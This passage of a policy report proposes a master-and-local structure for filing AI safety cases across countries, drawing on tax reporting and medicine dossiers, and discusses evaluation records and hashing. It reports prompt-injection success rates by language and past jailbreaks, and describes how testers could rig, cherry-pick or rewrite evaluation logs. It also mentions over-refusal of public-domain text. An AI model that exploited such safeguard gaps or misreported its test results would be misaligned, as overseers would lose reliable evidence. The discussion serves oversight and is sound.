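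The OECD's documents are inconsistent about when it fixed the problem. Its answers to questions about the statistics date the correction to November 2019. But the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) still describes companies and countries taking different approaches, and presents the exclusion of dividends from profit as a new clarification, which applies to all financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025. Under the guidance, the recipient excludes a payment from profit if the paying company's data record it as a dividend, but includes it if they record it as interest.

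Reporting began with the 2016 financial year. The OECD published statistics for 2022 in November 2025. At that pace, the first statistics compiled fully under the new rule will appear around 2028, after one missing instruction has affected about a decade of data.

Other faults also had mundane causes. Companies can choose which set of accounts to use and don't have to reconcile the report with their consolidated accounts. Income from partnerships that aren't tax residents anywhere can appear twice. The OECD also had to tell companies not to shorten 123,456,789 to 123,457, and to explain when to enter a tax refund as a negative number. In an automated comparison of thousands of reports, either error could easily look like a real difference between companies.

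Coverage is a fairly small problem. Only 54 of the 106 jurisdictions that accepted reports for 2022 contributed to the published statistics, but the OECD estimates that those 54 hold about 98% of all reports filed. Some of the others stayed out because they doubted the quality of their data.

### Whether to publish the reports

OECD members couldn't agree in 2015 to make the reports public, so outsiders normally see only anonymous totals. Campaign groups such as the Tax Justice Network have long wanted full publication. They argue that journalists, investors and voters could then question a company's tax arrangements and ask why an authority hadn't acted on them. A country outside the exchange network could at least read the published reports.

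The European Union now requires a public country-by-country report, separate from the confidential one. Groups whose financial year is the calendar year must publish their first reports by the end of December 2026. Mondaq's *Dutch Public Country-by-country Reporting* explains that anyone will be able to read them in the Dutch trade register and on company websites, and calculate a tax rate for each country shown. A company may temporarily withhold a figure if publishing it would seriously harm its commercial position, but must say that it has done so and why.

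The public version gives poorer countries less information than campaigners hoped. Companies must give separate figures for each country in the European Economic Area and for those on the EU's lists of problematic tax jurisdictions. They can usually combine the figures for all other countries into one total. A Kenyan journalist reading the German group's report might therefore find no separate figure for Kenya, unless Kenya were on one of those lists.

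Businesses worry that public tax reports will be misunderstood, read by rivals and costly to prepare. The law firm Matheson, which advises multinationals, warns in *Increased Publicity On MNE Taxes* (2026) that crude figures make easy headlines when readers lack context. The bank Nomura objected to the cost of Australia's plan for public reports in Shroff (2024), *Representation for Australia Public CbCR*. The OECD lets companies use local accounts, but Australia's draft required figures from audited consolidated accounts, so companies would have had to prepare similar reports from two sets of data. Some critics objected even to the confidential system, and the American Action Forum's *OECD BEPS Action Plan 13 Transfer Pricing Documentation* (2016) warned of significant new compliance burdens.

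The dividend error lends some support to the worry about misreading, since a journalist could easily have mistaken double counting for tax avoidance. But tax authorities had the same flawed figures in private, so confidentiality did not prevent the error. Voluntary publication isn't much of a compromise either, because the companies with the least to hide may publish first. Consistent with this, the companies that Godar and colleagues studied seemed to pay higher tax rates than the global average, and many reported relatively little profit in tax havens.

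### The medicines dossier

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in several countries uses the Common Technical Document. Regulators and drug companies agreed on this format in 2000 through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets shared technical standards for medicines. The EU and Japan made the format compulsory in 2003, and the United States later required an electronic version for most applications.

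The dossier has five modules:

- **Module 1** holds the regional material, such as application forms and the proposed label in the local language.
- **Module 2** summarises and discusses the evidence in the other common modules.
- **Module 3** covers quality, including what the medicine contains, how the company makes it and how long it keeps.
- **Module 4** contains reports of laboratory and animal studies.
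- **Module 5** contains reports of studies in people.

The ICH doesn't count Module 1 as part of the common document, because each region decides what goes into it. The common part isn't completely uniform either, since Module 3 has a section for regional information. The clinical overview in Module 2 is the part of the dossier closest to a safety case. In about 30 pages, the company argues that the benefits outweigh the risks.

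For medicines, a company submits the whole dossier separately to each regulator. There is nothing like the automatic exchange of country-by-country reports in tax, and a regulator that receives the dossier has no general duty to send it to others.

The ICH guideline gives companies a shared format for organising their evidence, but it doesn't determine which studies a regulator will require. Regulators also check the evidence differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely asks for data on individual patients and reruns analyses itself, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on the company's study reports.

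### Different decisions on the same evidence

Two regulators reached very different conclusions about the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design. Patients on the high dose declined more slowly than patients on a placebo in one trial but not in the other. The drug clearly reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, but it also caused swelling or bleeding in some patients' brains.

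The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which allows approval based on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency accepted the reduction in amyloid as that measurement. Six months later the EMA's expert committee recommended refusal. It thought the trials conflicted and that nobody had established a link between less amyloid and better health. The disagreement was partly about the science and partly a result of the American legal route, so a better-organised dossier would not have resolved either part.

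Lecanemab, a similar drug, led to a narrower disagreement. The FDA gave it full approval in July 2023. The EMA's committee first recommended refusal, then in November 2024 supported the drug only for patients with at most one copy of a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. The American label warns about this risk but doesn't exclude patients with two copies. Both agencies relied mainly on the same trial of about 1,800 people but differed on how much risk was acceptable.

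Disagreements like these are uncommon. When staff of the two agencies compared their decisions on new medicines from 2014 to 2016, they found that the agencies had agreed on approval in more than nine cases out of ten. When the agencies differed, they usually disagreed about whether the medicine worked well enough. The common format makes the source of a disagreement easier to find, because both agencies can look at the same section of the dossier. The format doesn't oblige either agency to accept the other's conclusion, although governments have agreed to accept each other's safety test data for chemicals.

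### What the two systems presuppose

Both systems depend on agreed units. Tax authorities can compare profits because companies already report in money and keep accounts under established rules. Even so, one unclear definition caused years of trouble. The ICH spent most of the 1990s agreeing on how to run and report studies before it completed the common dossier. It also developed a shared dictionary for side effects, so that a headache gets the same code in a Japanese trial as in an American one.

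They also need a subject that stays unchanged long enough to describe. A company can finish its accounts once the financial year ends. A medicine has a fixed composition and a defined manufacturing process, and the company must notify the regulator or seek its approval before making significant changes. An AI developer, by contrast, may update a model several times a year.

Finally, the company must be legally required to file. A medicine maker has the strongest reason to comply, because it can't normally sell a new medicine without an approved application. Tax filing relies on national laws and penalties, which vary so much that the OECD warned in 2015 that companies might prepare one country's documents more carefully than another's. Some of the first country-by-country reports were voluntary, and the OECD still cautions against comparing the 2016 figures with later years, partly because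 filing later became compulsory.

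## Dividing an AI safety file into common and local parts

A developer could divide its safety documents on a model into a master file, the same for every country, and a local file for each country where it offers the model. No government appears to run such a system for AI, so this is a proposed design that borrows from tax and medicines filings.

In most cases, a statement about the model belongs in the master file if it would stay true when the company started offering the model in another country, and in a local file if it could become false. For example, "The company finished training the model in March" belongs in the master file, but "Users can't turn off the content filter" belongs in a local file because the company might sell a version without the filter in some countries.

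### What goes in each file

The developer starts by identifying the model, since every later entry must refer to a particular version. It then adds whatever follows from the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from company-wide policy. Last, it writes the local files, which describe what people in each country can use.

| Element | File | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model identity | Master | Both files must refer to the same version |
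| Training summary | Master | The company trains the model once for all countries |
| Capability evaluations | Master | What a model can do without safeguards depends mostly on its weights |
| Company-wide safeguards | Master | The company builds them once and applies them by default |
| Weight security | Master | A thief who copies the weights in one country can use them anywhere |
| Local languages | Local | Safeguards can work less well in some languages |
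| Access tiers | Local | Approved customers in one country may get answers that others don't |
| Product features | Local | Web search or other tools may be available only in some countries |
| Local partners | Local | A partner may add its own instructions or remove a safeguard |
| Legal definitions | Local | Countries count different harms |
| Responsible local entity | Local | The authority needs a company it can question |

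The safety framework can go into the master file unchanged, because it covers all of a developer's frontier models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework.

Some elements don't fit entirely in one file. A capability evaluation applies in every country only if the model has roughly the same tools there as it had in the test. If a local partner connects the model to laboratory equipment, the earlier result may understate the model's capabilities in that country. Safeguards need an entry in both files. The master file explains how the company built a filter, and the local file specifies which products use it. Weight security also needs an entry in both files if a partner runs the model in its own data centre, because the local file then has to cover that site.

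Legal definitions can change the correct answer to a test question. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of safeguards by government institutes. The Canadian team found that some copyright questions no longer tested misuse, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A model that refused to reproduce the poem would be overcautious there but might be correct in a country with a longer copyright term.

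### One model in the EU, South Korea and Japan

Take the Californian company that offers its model in the EU, South Korea and Japan. Suppose Europeans use the company's own app. In Korea a telecoms company builds the model into its assistant. In Japan the company sells only to businesses, and it switches off the filter for biology laboratories that it has approved. The company writes one master file and three local files:

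| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible entity | Irish subsidiary | Domestic representative, if the company is large enough in Korea | Japanese subsidiary |
| Main languages | French, German and others | Korean | Japanese |
| Product | The company's app, with web search | The partner's assistant | Direct access for businesses |
| Access | Same safeguards for everyone | Same safeguards for everyone | No filter for approved laboratories |
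| Legal content | The EU's systemic risks, including manipulation | Results of risk management for the ministry | None required |

The Korean file would be harder to write than it looks, because Korean law requires the operator of a model this large to monitor safety incidents, but the telecoms company sees the users' conversations first. The master file can't cover this arrangement, so the local file has to explain what the telecoms company monitors and how quickly it tells the developer about a problem.

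Japan probably needs the most careful local file, even though its law is the least demanding, because it is the only one of the three jurisdictions where some customers use the model without its filter. A company that wrote local files only where the law required them would not write one for Japan.

### One claim about refusing dangerous requests

Suppose the company claims in the master file that the model refuses dangerous requests. Its evidence is a test it ran in English with the filter on, in which the model refused 1,980 of 2,000 requests for help with weapons and attacks.

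Some of this evidence holds in all three markets. The model's refusal training and the filter's design are the same everywhere. The 99% refusal rate also applies to someone in Seoul who writes in English with the filter on, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to that person in Korean.

In the joint test described by Vij and colleagues, the institutes evaluated two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in ten languages. In every language, the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result, and the average gap for French was about 1%.

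The gaps were larger when testers attacked the safeguards. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes instructions meant to override the model's existing ones. Japan's institute found that these attacks succeeded against one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. Against the other model, the rates were 23% and 33%. In Korean, at least one of the two models handled such attacks acceptably only about half the time. Both models did 8 to 10 percentage points worse in French than in English, even though the French average looked reassuring.

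These figures come mostly from single runs on two older models and cover questions about crime, privacy and copyright, so they can't show how a current model would handle questions about weapons. Both models also protected privacy better in some other languages than in English. Still, the results show that a company can't assume its English refusal rate applies in Japan.

The safety gap between English and other languages has narrowed since 2023, when another team got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) still finds a gap, though a much smaller one, in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model tested in English and five other languages. The copyright questions had to be discarded because the model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba. A model can therefore look safe in a language simply because it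 writes that language badly, and it could stop looking safe when it improves.

The local Japanese file needs at least some marking by people who read Japanese. Translating the questions and letting another AI model mark the answers would cost less, but it would miss a lot. On one set of 400 Japanese questions, Vij and colleagues' human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The automated judge had approved 40 of the 81 and 19 of the 30.

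Test results for a particular language are harder to assign to one jurisdiction, because someone in Paris can attack the model in Japanese if that works better. Japanese-language testing belongs in Japan's local file, where the local authority can judge its quality, but any serious weakness it reveals should go into the master file too.

For the approved laboratories, the claim fails even in English. The company deliberately switched off the filter for them, perhaps because it kept blocking vaccine researchers, so the 99% result no longer applies. The safety case has to argue instead that the company controls who can ask. The evidence would cover how the company checks that a laboratory is real, which employees get access, and what happens when one of them asks for something unrelated to the laboratory's work. Most of that evidence is specific to Japan.

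### How a local argument can cite a common one

Engineers already write safety arguments in parts. In a modular safety case, each module has its own argument and evidence, and can rely on another module's conclusion without repeating the argument for it. This helps when no single organisation knows the whole system. *Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) applies the method to factories that use components from several suppliers. A supplier can vouch for its own component but can say little about the safety of the whole factory. The developer is in a similar position with the Korean assistant, because it knows a lot about the model and much less about the partner's product.

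The division into common and local parts has a precedent too. *WAP* (2021) mentions DECOS, an earlier project on embedded components that balanced reusable, generic safety cases with cases for particular applications.

The modules need a precise connection. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), that connection is a contract: a module shows that certain safety requirements are satisfied, and this justifies confidence in a guarantee. The company's master file might guarantee that the model refuses at least 98% of dangerous requests of the kinds it tested, which leaves a small margin below the measured 99%. The guarantee would come with four assumptions, and each local file would have to check them:

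| Assumption | EU | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user writes in English | Often false | Usually false | Usually false |
| The filter is on | True | True | False for approved laboratories |
| Nobody has added instructions to the model | True | False, because the partner adds its own | False, because business customers add theirs |
| The model has the same tools as in the test | True, if the test included web search | Depends on the partner | Depends on the customer |

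If an assumption is false for some users, the company can't use the guarantee for them until it has other evidence, though the guarantee itself isn't wrong. For the Korean assistant, the company could repeat the test in Korean with the partner's instructions in place.

It should test the language and the instructions together, because two safe parts can be unsafe in combination. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) illustrates this with a European train control system. One module covers the equipment on the train, another covers the equipment beside the track, and a third combines their arguments. The method doesn't assume that the combination is safe, so whoever writes a module has to identify what it depends on. In the Korean assistant, the filter might work well in Korean and the partner's instructions might be harmless in English. But if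 those instructions also told the model to answer in a mixture of languages, the filter might miss answers it would otherwise catch.

It isn't clear how well the method carries over to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries and known ways of failing. Railway engineers can specify which signals pass between the train and the track, but a language model accepts any text, and developers discover many of its abilities only after training. The company's list of assumptions could therefore be incomplete. The list would still be useful to an authority because it shows what the company considered, but a local file that satisfies every listed assumption isn't proof of safety.

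### METR's sample and OpenAI's framework

The two documents closest to a master file are safety frameworks, so they describe a company's policy and contain no results for a particular model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, with sections for a real company to fill in. METR based the first version on the third draft of the EU Code and published it in English, French and Chinese. The August 2025 version follows the final Code, and the November version also draws on California's SB 53, but METR lists no translations of either. METR has placed the text in the public domain, so any company can adapt it.

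The November version has a key that marks whether each passage comes from EU rules, SB 53 or neither. A master file could use the same kind of key so that an authority could find the passages relevant to its own law. The sample also lists what a model report should contain, including differences in risks and safeguards between versions of a model. Some local differences could go under that item, though the sample organises them by version, not by country.

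The first version of METR's sample describes access tiers. A company would verify customers before giving them access to a model's advanced chemical and biological capabilities, and could send everyone else's requests to a less capable model. Under the template, the company doesn't have to record where it offers each tier, which the Japanese authority would need to know.

METR's sample policy mainly lacks the evidence a master file needs. The French and Chinese translations let more people read the policy, but they don't show whether a model refuses requests in those languages. METR also says it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied it would have a sensible structure but would still need to set and defend its own limits.

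OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is a single public document meant to meet two sets of rules. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. OpenAI also treats the EU's model report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names.

The framework includes a little local content. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for following the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU Code. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework doesn't mention Korea or Japan, so an authority in either country wouldn't find a company responsible there. It also doesn't cover how well safeguards work in different languages, or what changes for approved customers.

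OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the European concept and California's catastrophic risk. This keeps the document short, but it obscures differences that matter when a company files, such as California's narrower definition of hacking risks. A master file could describe each test result once, and each local file could then explain how that jurisdiction's law applies to it.

### Four objections

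A common file may fall to the weakest standard, because companies save effort by writing the least that will satisfy everyone. OpenAI describes its governance framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. But the harms covered by the governance framework include manipulation, which California's definition leaves out, although OpenAI hasn't yet set detailed risk tiers for it.

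Authorities could prevent the sinking by requiring the master file to meet the most demanding standard for each element. For most elements that would now be the EU Code's safety chapter, which a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents* presents as a possible starting point for global standards. But Korea can't easily force a company to follow a European code, and Japan has no filing duty to attach the requirement to. A company could also keep the master file thin and put the detail in its EU file, where other authorities wouldn't see it. Unless the authorities agree on a minimum, this objection is probably right.

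Critics could also object that the developer decides what counts as common. A company that had tested its model only in English could put the refusal claim in the master file, where it would seem to cover Japan. The company could do this without being dishonest. Lee and colleagues note that a "robustness claim" can mean different things to different teams.

The best protection is to treat every claim as local until the developer explains why it holds everywhere. Authorities could also set the list of elements, as medicine regulators did for the common dossier. The developer would still write the assumptions and could leave out an inconvenient one, but an authority that knows the local product might notice the omission. The Korean ministry, for example, could ask the telecoms company what instructions it had added.

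Theft is another risk, because a complete master file could contain dangerous test results, working attacks and details of how the company protects the weights. If ten authorities each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, assuming the leaks were independent. Lee and colleagues propose a shared registry of verified safety cases, which could reduce the number of copies, but a single break-in might then expose the files of many companies.

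For a sensitive item, the master file could contain only a description and the name of whoever holds it, and authorities could ask to read the item itself under supervision. This seems good enough for weight security. OpenAI already publishes a general list of measures, such as encryption and approval by several people, and few foreign authorities need to know where the encryption keys are. The approach works less well for attacks that get past the safeguards, because the Japanese institute would need the exact wording to find out whether an attack also works in Japanese.

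The last objection is that small authorities may never read beyond the summary, though reading is only part of their difficulty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In each test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. The records, which may be incomplete, show no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing resources of its own, so it might be unable to check the master file even if it read all of it.

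The local file could be written for such an authority and open with the list of assumptions in the local language, so that a small team would know which few claims to check first. Kenya's staff have already built test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and they can judge an answer in Kiswahili better than most foreign institutes can. That skill matters because automated marking in the joint test of AI agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

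Some checks also take little time and computing power. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested a small model on a consumer computer in about two hours, although it relied on machine translation and automated marking. To check a closed frontier model, an authority needs access from the developer. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. A developer could grant the same access along with the local file, so that an authority that doubts the claim about Kiswahili could test it.

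## What makes a filed evaluation record complete and traceable

A foreign authority that doubts a claim in the master file has to check the evaluation record behind it. The authority should be able to interpret that record without contacting the tester and trace it to one specific model version. Few published records allow either.

### The fields a reader abroad needs

Suppose the Californian company reports its refusal test in a system card with an invented but fairly typical sentence: "In safety testing, the model refused 99% of dangerous requests." A full record of the same test could look like this:

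| Field | Entry in the record | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint | Release version, saved on 14 March 2026 | The result could belong to an earlier version |
| System instructions (text the model receives before the user's message) | The default text from the company's app, attached in full | Business customers who write their own instructions could see fewer refusals |
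| Safeguards | Refusal training and filter on; testers didn't try to get past them | Readers could credit the model with refusals that came from the filter |
| Harness | Inspect, one message per conversation | Readers could assume that the result covers long conversations |
| Tools | None | Readers could apply the result to a product with web search |
| Task set | Version 2 of a private set, 2,040 requests in English | An easier new version could look like a safer model |
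| Runs | One per request | A model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt |
| Scoring rule | A refusal contains no usable step; an AI model marked every answer and two chemists checked 200 | A polite refusal followed by half the instructions could count as a refusal |
| Exclusions | 40 requests, because the server returned an error | The missing requests could hide failures |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 99.4% | Readers couldn't tell whether the result clearly exceeds the guaranteed 98% |
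| Tester and date | The company's safety team, 20 March 2026 | Readers couldn't allow for the tester's interests or notice an old test |

The 40 excluded requests could put the model below the 98% refusal rate that the company guarantees in the master file. If the model had given dangerous answers to all of them, its refusal rate would be 1,980 out of 2,040, or 97.1%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this possibility, because it covers only chance variation in the requests that the company counted.

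The number of runs matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which a developer could work through in order:

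1. **Threat relevance.** The developer explains which ability and which kind of attacker the test concerns, and gives an example question.
2. **Test construction and scoring.** It gives the number and format of the questions and describes who wrote the answer key and who marked the answers.
3. **Elicitation.** It identifies the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
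4. **Performance.** It reports scores with their uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions.
5. **Baseline.** It reports how well people did on the same test and who they were.
6. **Interpretation.** It draws a conclusion, explains what would prove that conclusion wrong, and reports how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

The developer should also state which scores would count as evidence of a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a developer commits before the test to treating a score below 60%, the level of human novices, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A developer that chose the threshold after seeing the model's score could set it just above that score.

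A reviewer gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. Only information in the report itself counts, even if the benchmark's original paper contains the rest. This helps a foreign authority, which doesn't have to look for missing details elsewhere. But McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. A report could earn full marks by thoroughly describing a badly flawed test.

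*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best results for the other two reports were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

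Some of the missing details would change how a reader understands the results. The Gemini report didn't compare the model with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outperformed them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. The report used an easier answer format than the one the test's designers later recommended, and in their format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

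These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed. STREAM still appears to be at version 1, and there seems to be no public count of the developers that follow it.

### Inspect logs and shared schemas

People fill in a STREAM report by hand, but software can record many of the same details while a test runs. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every test. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log includes:

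- the name and version of the task, and the exact version of the test's code
- how many times the model attempted each question, and any limits on time or computing
- the scoring method, and how many answers the scorer did and didn't mark
- each question with the model's answer, its score and any error
- changes to the settings during the run, with who made them, when and why

The log can also show that the test's code contained changes nobody had saved to its version history. In that case, the recorded version doesn't fully identify what the tester ran.

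The log has two gaps that matter for a safety filing. It identifies the model by name, but a company can use the same name for a new version. It also has no dedicated field for whether the developer's own filter was on, so the tester would have to add that as a note.

A full log can take up several gigabytes, so an authority could first send only the header, which contains the settings and overall scores, and let the recipient ask for individual answers. The recipient can read a foreign log without running any of the code it names, but repeating or rescoring the test runs that code, which could be hostile. UK AISI's *Log Files* therefore advises users to repeat or rescore tests only from logs they trust.

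Other organisations' tools can also read these logs, including one from Transluce, a research lab that builds software for studying how AI agents behave. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides another, and also converts results from other testing tools, leaderboards and papers into a shared schema (a fixed list of fields that software can read). Each record identifies the evaluator, the model, the settings and what each score means, such as whether a lower number is better. The schema omits unknown settings instead of filling in defaults, so readers can see the gaps.

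By May 2026 the project's public database held more than 200,000 results from 31 reporting formats, but many fields were empty. Averaged across the formats, 23% of records gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, and 27% named the service that ran the model. Across all results, only 2% named the service, because the largest sources were the least complete. A common format makes missing details easy to count, but it can't recover them.

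*EvalCards* (2025) offers developers another competing format, which it describes as preliminary and in need of testing. It recommends measuring both how much work a format creates and how well readers understand it, which seems sensible for developers that must file in several countries.

### How complete published records are

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed for a minimal attempt to reproduce them. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the expected documentation was available.

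Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, developers had filled in none of the settings and outsiders had filled in 16.6%. Such overlap was rare, since only one party had reported in 98.2% of cases.

These figures come mostly from ordinary public benchmarks and don't show how often models are dangerous. They also don't show that developers failed to keep the missing details. An authority with legal powers could probably get many of those details by asking.

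*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored public documentation more broadly. Three AI agents looked for information on 50 models and voted on whether each item was detailed, only mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations made up 25% of the score, and critical risks, such as weapons and hacking, made up another 20%. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

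Tests for deception accounted for the most missing points, 148 of a possible 200 across the 50 models. Some of this loss may be harmless, because the sample included vision models, for which a deception test may make little sense.

The whole exercise cost less than $3, so an authority could repeat it whenever a developer updates a document. But the score rewards disclosure, so a company that described in detail how easily users got past its safeguards would earn more points than one that had strong safeguards but didn't describe them. The paper refers to 23 scored items although its table lists 36, so the exact totals may be unreliable.

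*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses company policies instead of test results. It scores twelve safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall seems avoidable.

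Anthropic's scores of 80% in the Atlas and 34% here don't conflict, because a company can publish a lot about a model while making few firm commitments about managing risk. The framework scores measure only what companies promise, which may be more or less than what they do.

The frameworks of all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Even with a complete evaluation record, an authority couldn't determine whether a model had crossed a limit that vague. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a list of changes, so a record should identify the version of the framework that applied at the time of the test.

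### Redaction and translation

A company may have good reason to remove a working attack or the details of a pathogen from an evaluation record. Whether the law allows the removal is a separate question from whether the recipient can see that something is missing.

In STREAM's example of a redacted answer, a marker replaces each missing passage and gives its approximate length, such as four laboratory steps of about 600 words, so the reader can still judge how demanding the task was. The developer is also supposed to show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement would be more useful if it listed what the body had read, since a body that saw only a summary can't vouch for the full test.

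An Inspect log also lists the identifier of every question and how many the model completed without an error, so a recipient can compare these with the answers in the file to check for missing ones. An omitted test is harder to notice. One way to detect it would be for the company to give an authority a numbered list of planned tests before running them, so the authority could ask about any that never arrived.

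Fixed fields also make translation easier. Software can display "filter: on" in Korean or Japanese without anyone interpreting it. Free text is less predictable. Mamirov and colleagues found 97 different headings for information about how to use a model, so a translator would often have to guess whether two headings meant the same thing. Records should keep the test questions in their original language, with a translation beside them, because the model was tested only on the original.

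### Whether two files describe the same model, and whether a log has changed

Names are a poor way to match files. Reuel and colleagues note that one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", depending on the source. A hash, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, would work better. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. If the local files for the EU and Japan contain the same hash of the weights, they refer to the same weights, and neither authority has to receive the weights themselves.

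The authorities would still have to trust that the company calculated the hash from the model it actually runs, unless an outside evaluator watched it do so. The filter and the system instructions can differ between countries, so the company could provide separate hashes for those.

Inspect offers some protection against unexplained changes to a log. If someone corrects a score using the tool's editing function, the log keeps the old value along with the editor's name and reason. But UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, so a dishonest tester could rewrite the history as well. Hashes could prevent this, even for a log with redactions:

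1. When the test ends, software adds a random string to each entry, so that nobody can work out a missing entry by guessing, and calculates a hash for each one.
2. It combines these into one overall hash, which the tester sends to an outside body the same day.
3. Later, the company removes entry 57 because it contains a working attack, and leaves that entry's hash in its place.
4. The recipient recalculates the hashes of the other entries, adds the one for entry 57, and checks that the overall hash matches the one the outside body holds.

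A match means that only entry 57 is missing and that nobody has changed the rest since the day of the test. It can't show that the test was run honestly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning. An unaltered record of a rigged test would be as misleading as an altered record. A company could also run a test five times and send in the hash of the best result.

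For models from many providers, Inspect also logs each request's identifier, which the provider can look up in its own records. This helps when an outside institute tests a company's model, because both organisations then hold evidence of the same exchange. The identifier adds little when a company tests its own model on its own servers, because the company controls both sets of records.

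## When evaluation results from different records can be compared

Two complete and honest records of the same model can contain different scores, because testers have to make choices that affect the results. Before an authority concludes that one model is more dangerous than another, it has to find out whether the difference in scores comes from the models or from those choices.

### Two harnesses, two scores on one day

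In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks of general reasoning, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The harnesses differed mainly in what information they retained for the model. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so Astra could build on its earlier work.

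The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, the maximum for the 62.7% run and a lower one for the 99.9% run. At the maximum setting, the scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. The reasoning setting matters much more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than with the Provider Adapter, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

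Much of the press then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is an eightfold improvement rather than a nearly thirteenfold one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar gain from keeping the model's reasoning and condensing conversations.

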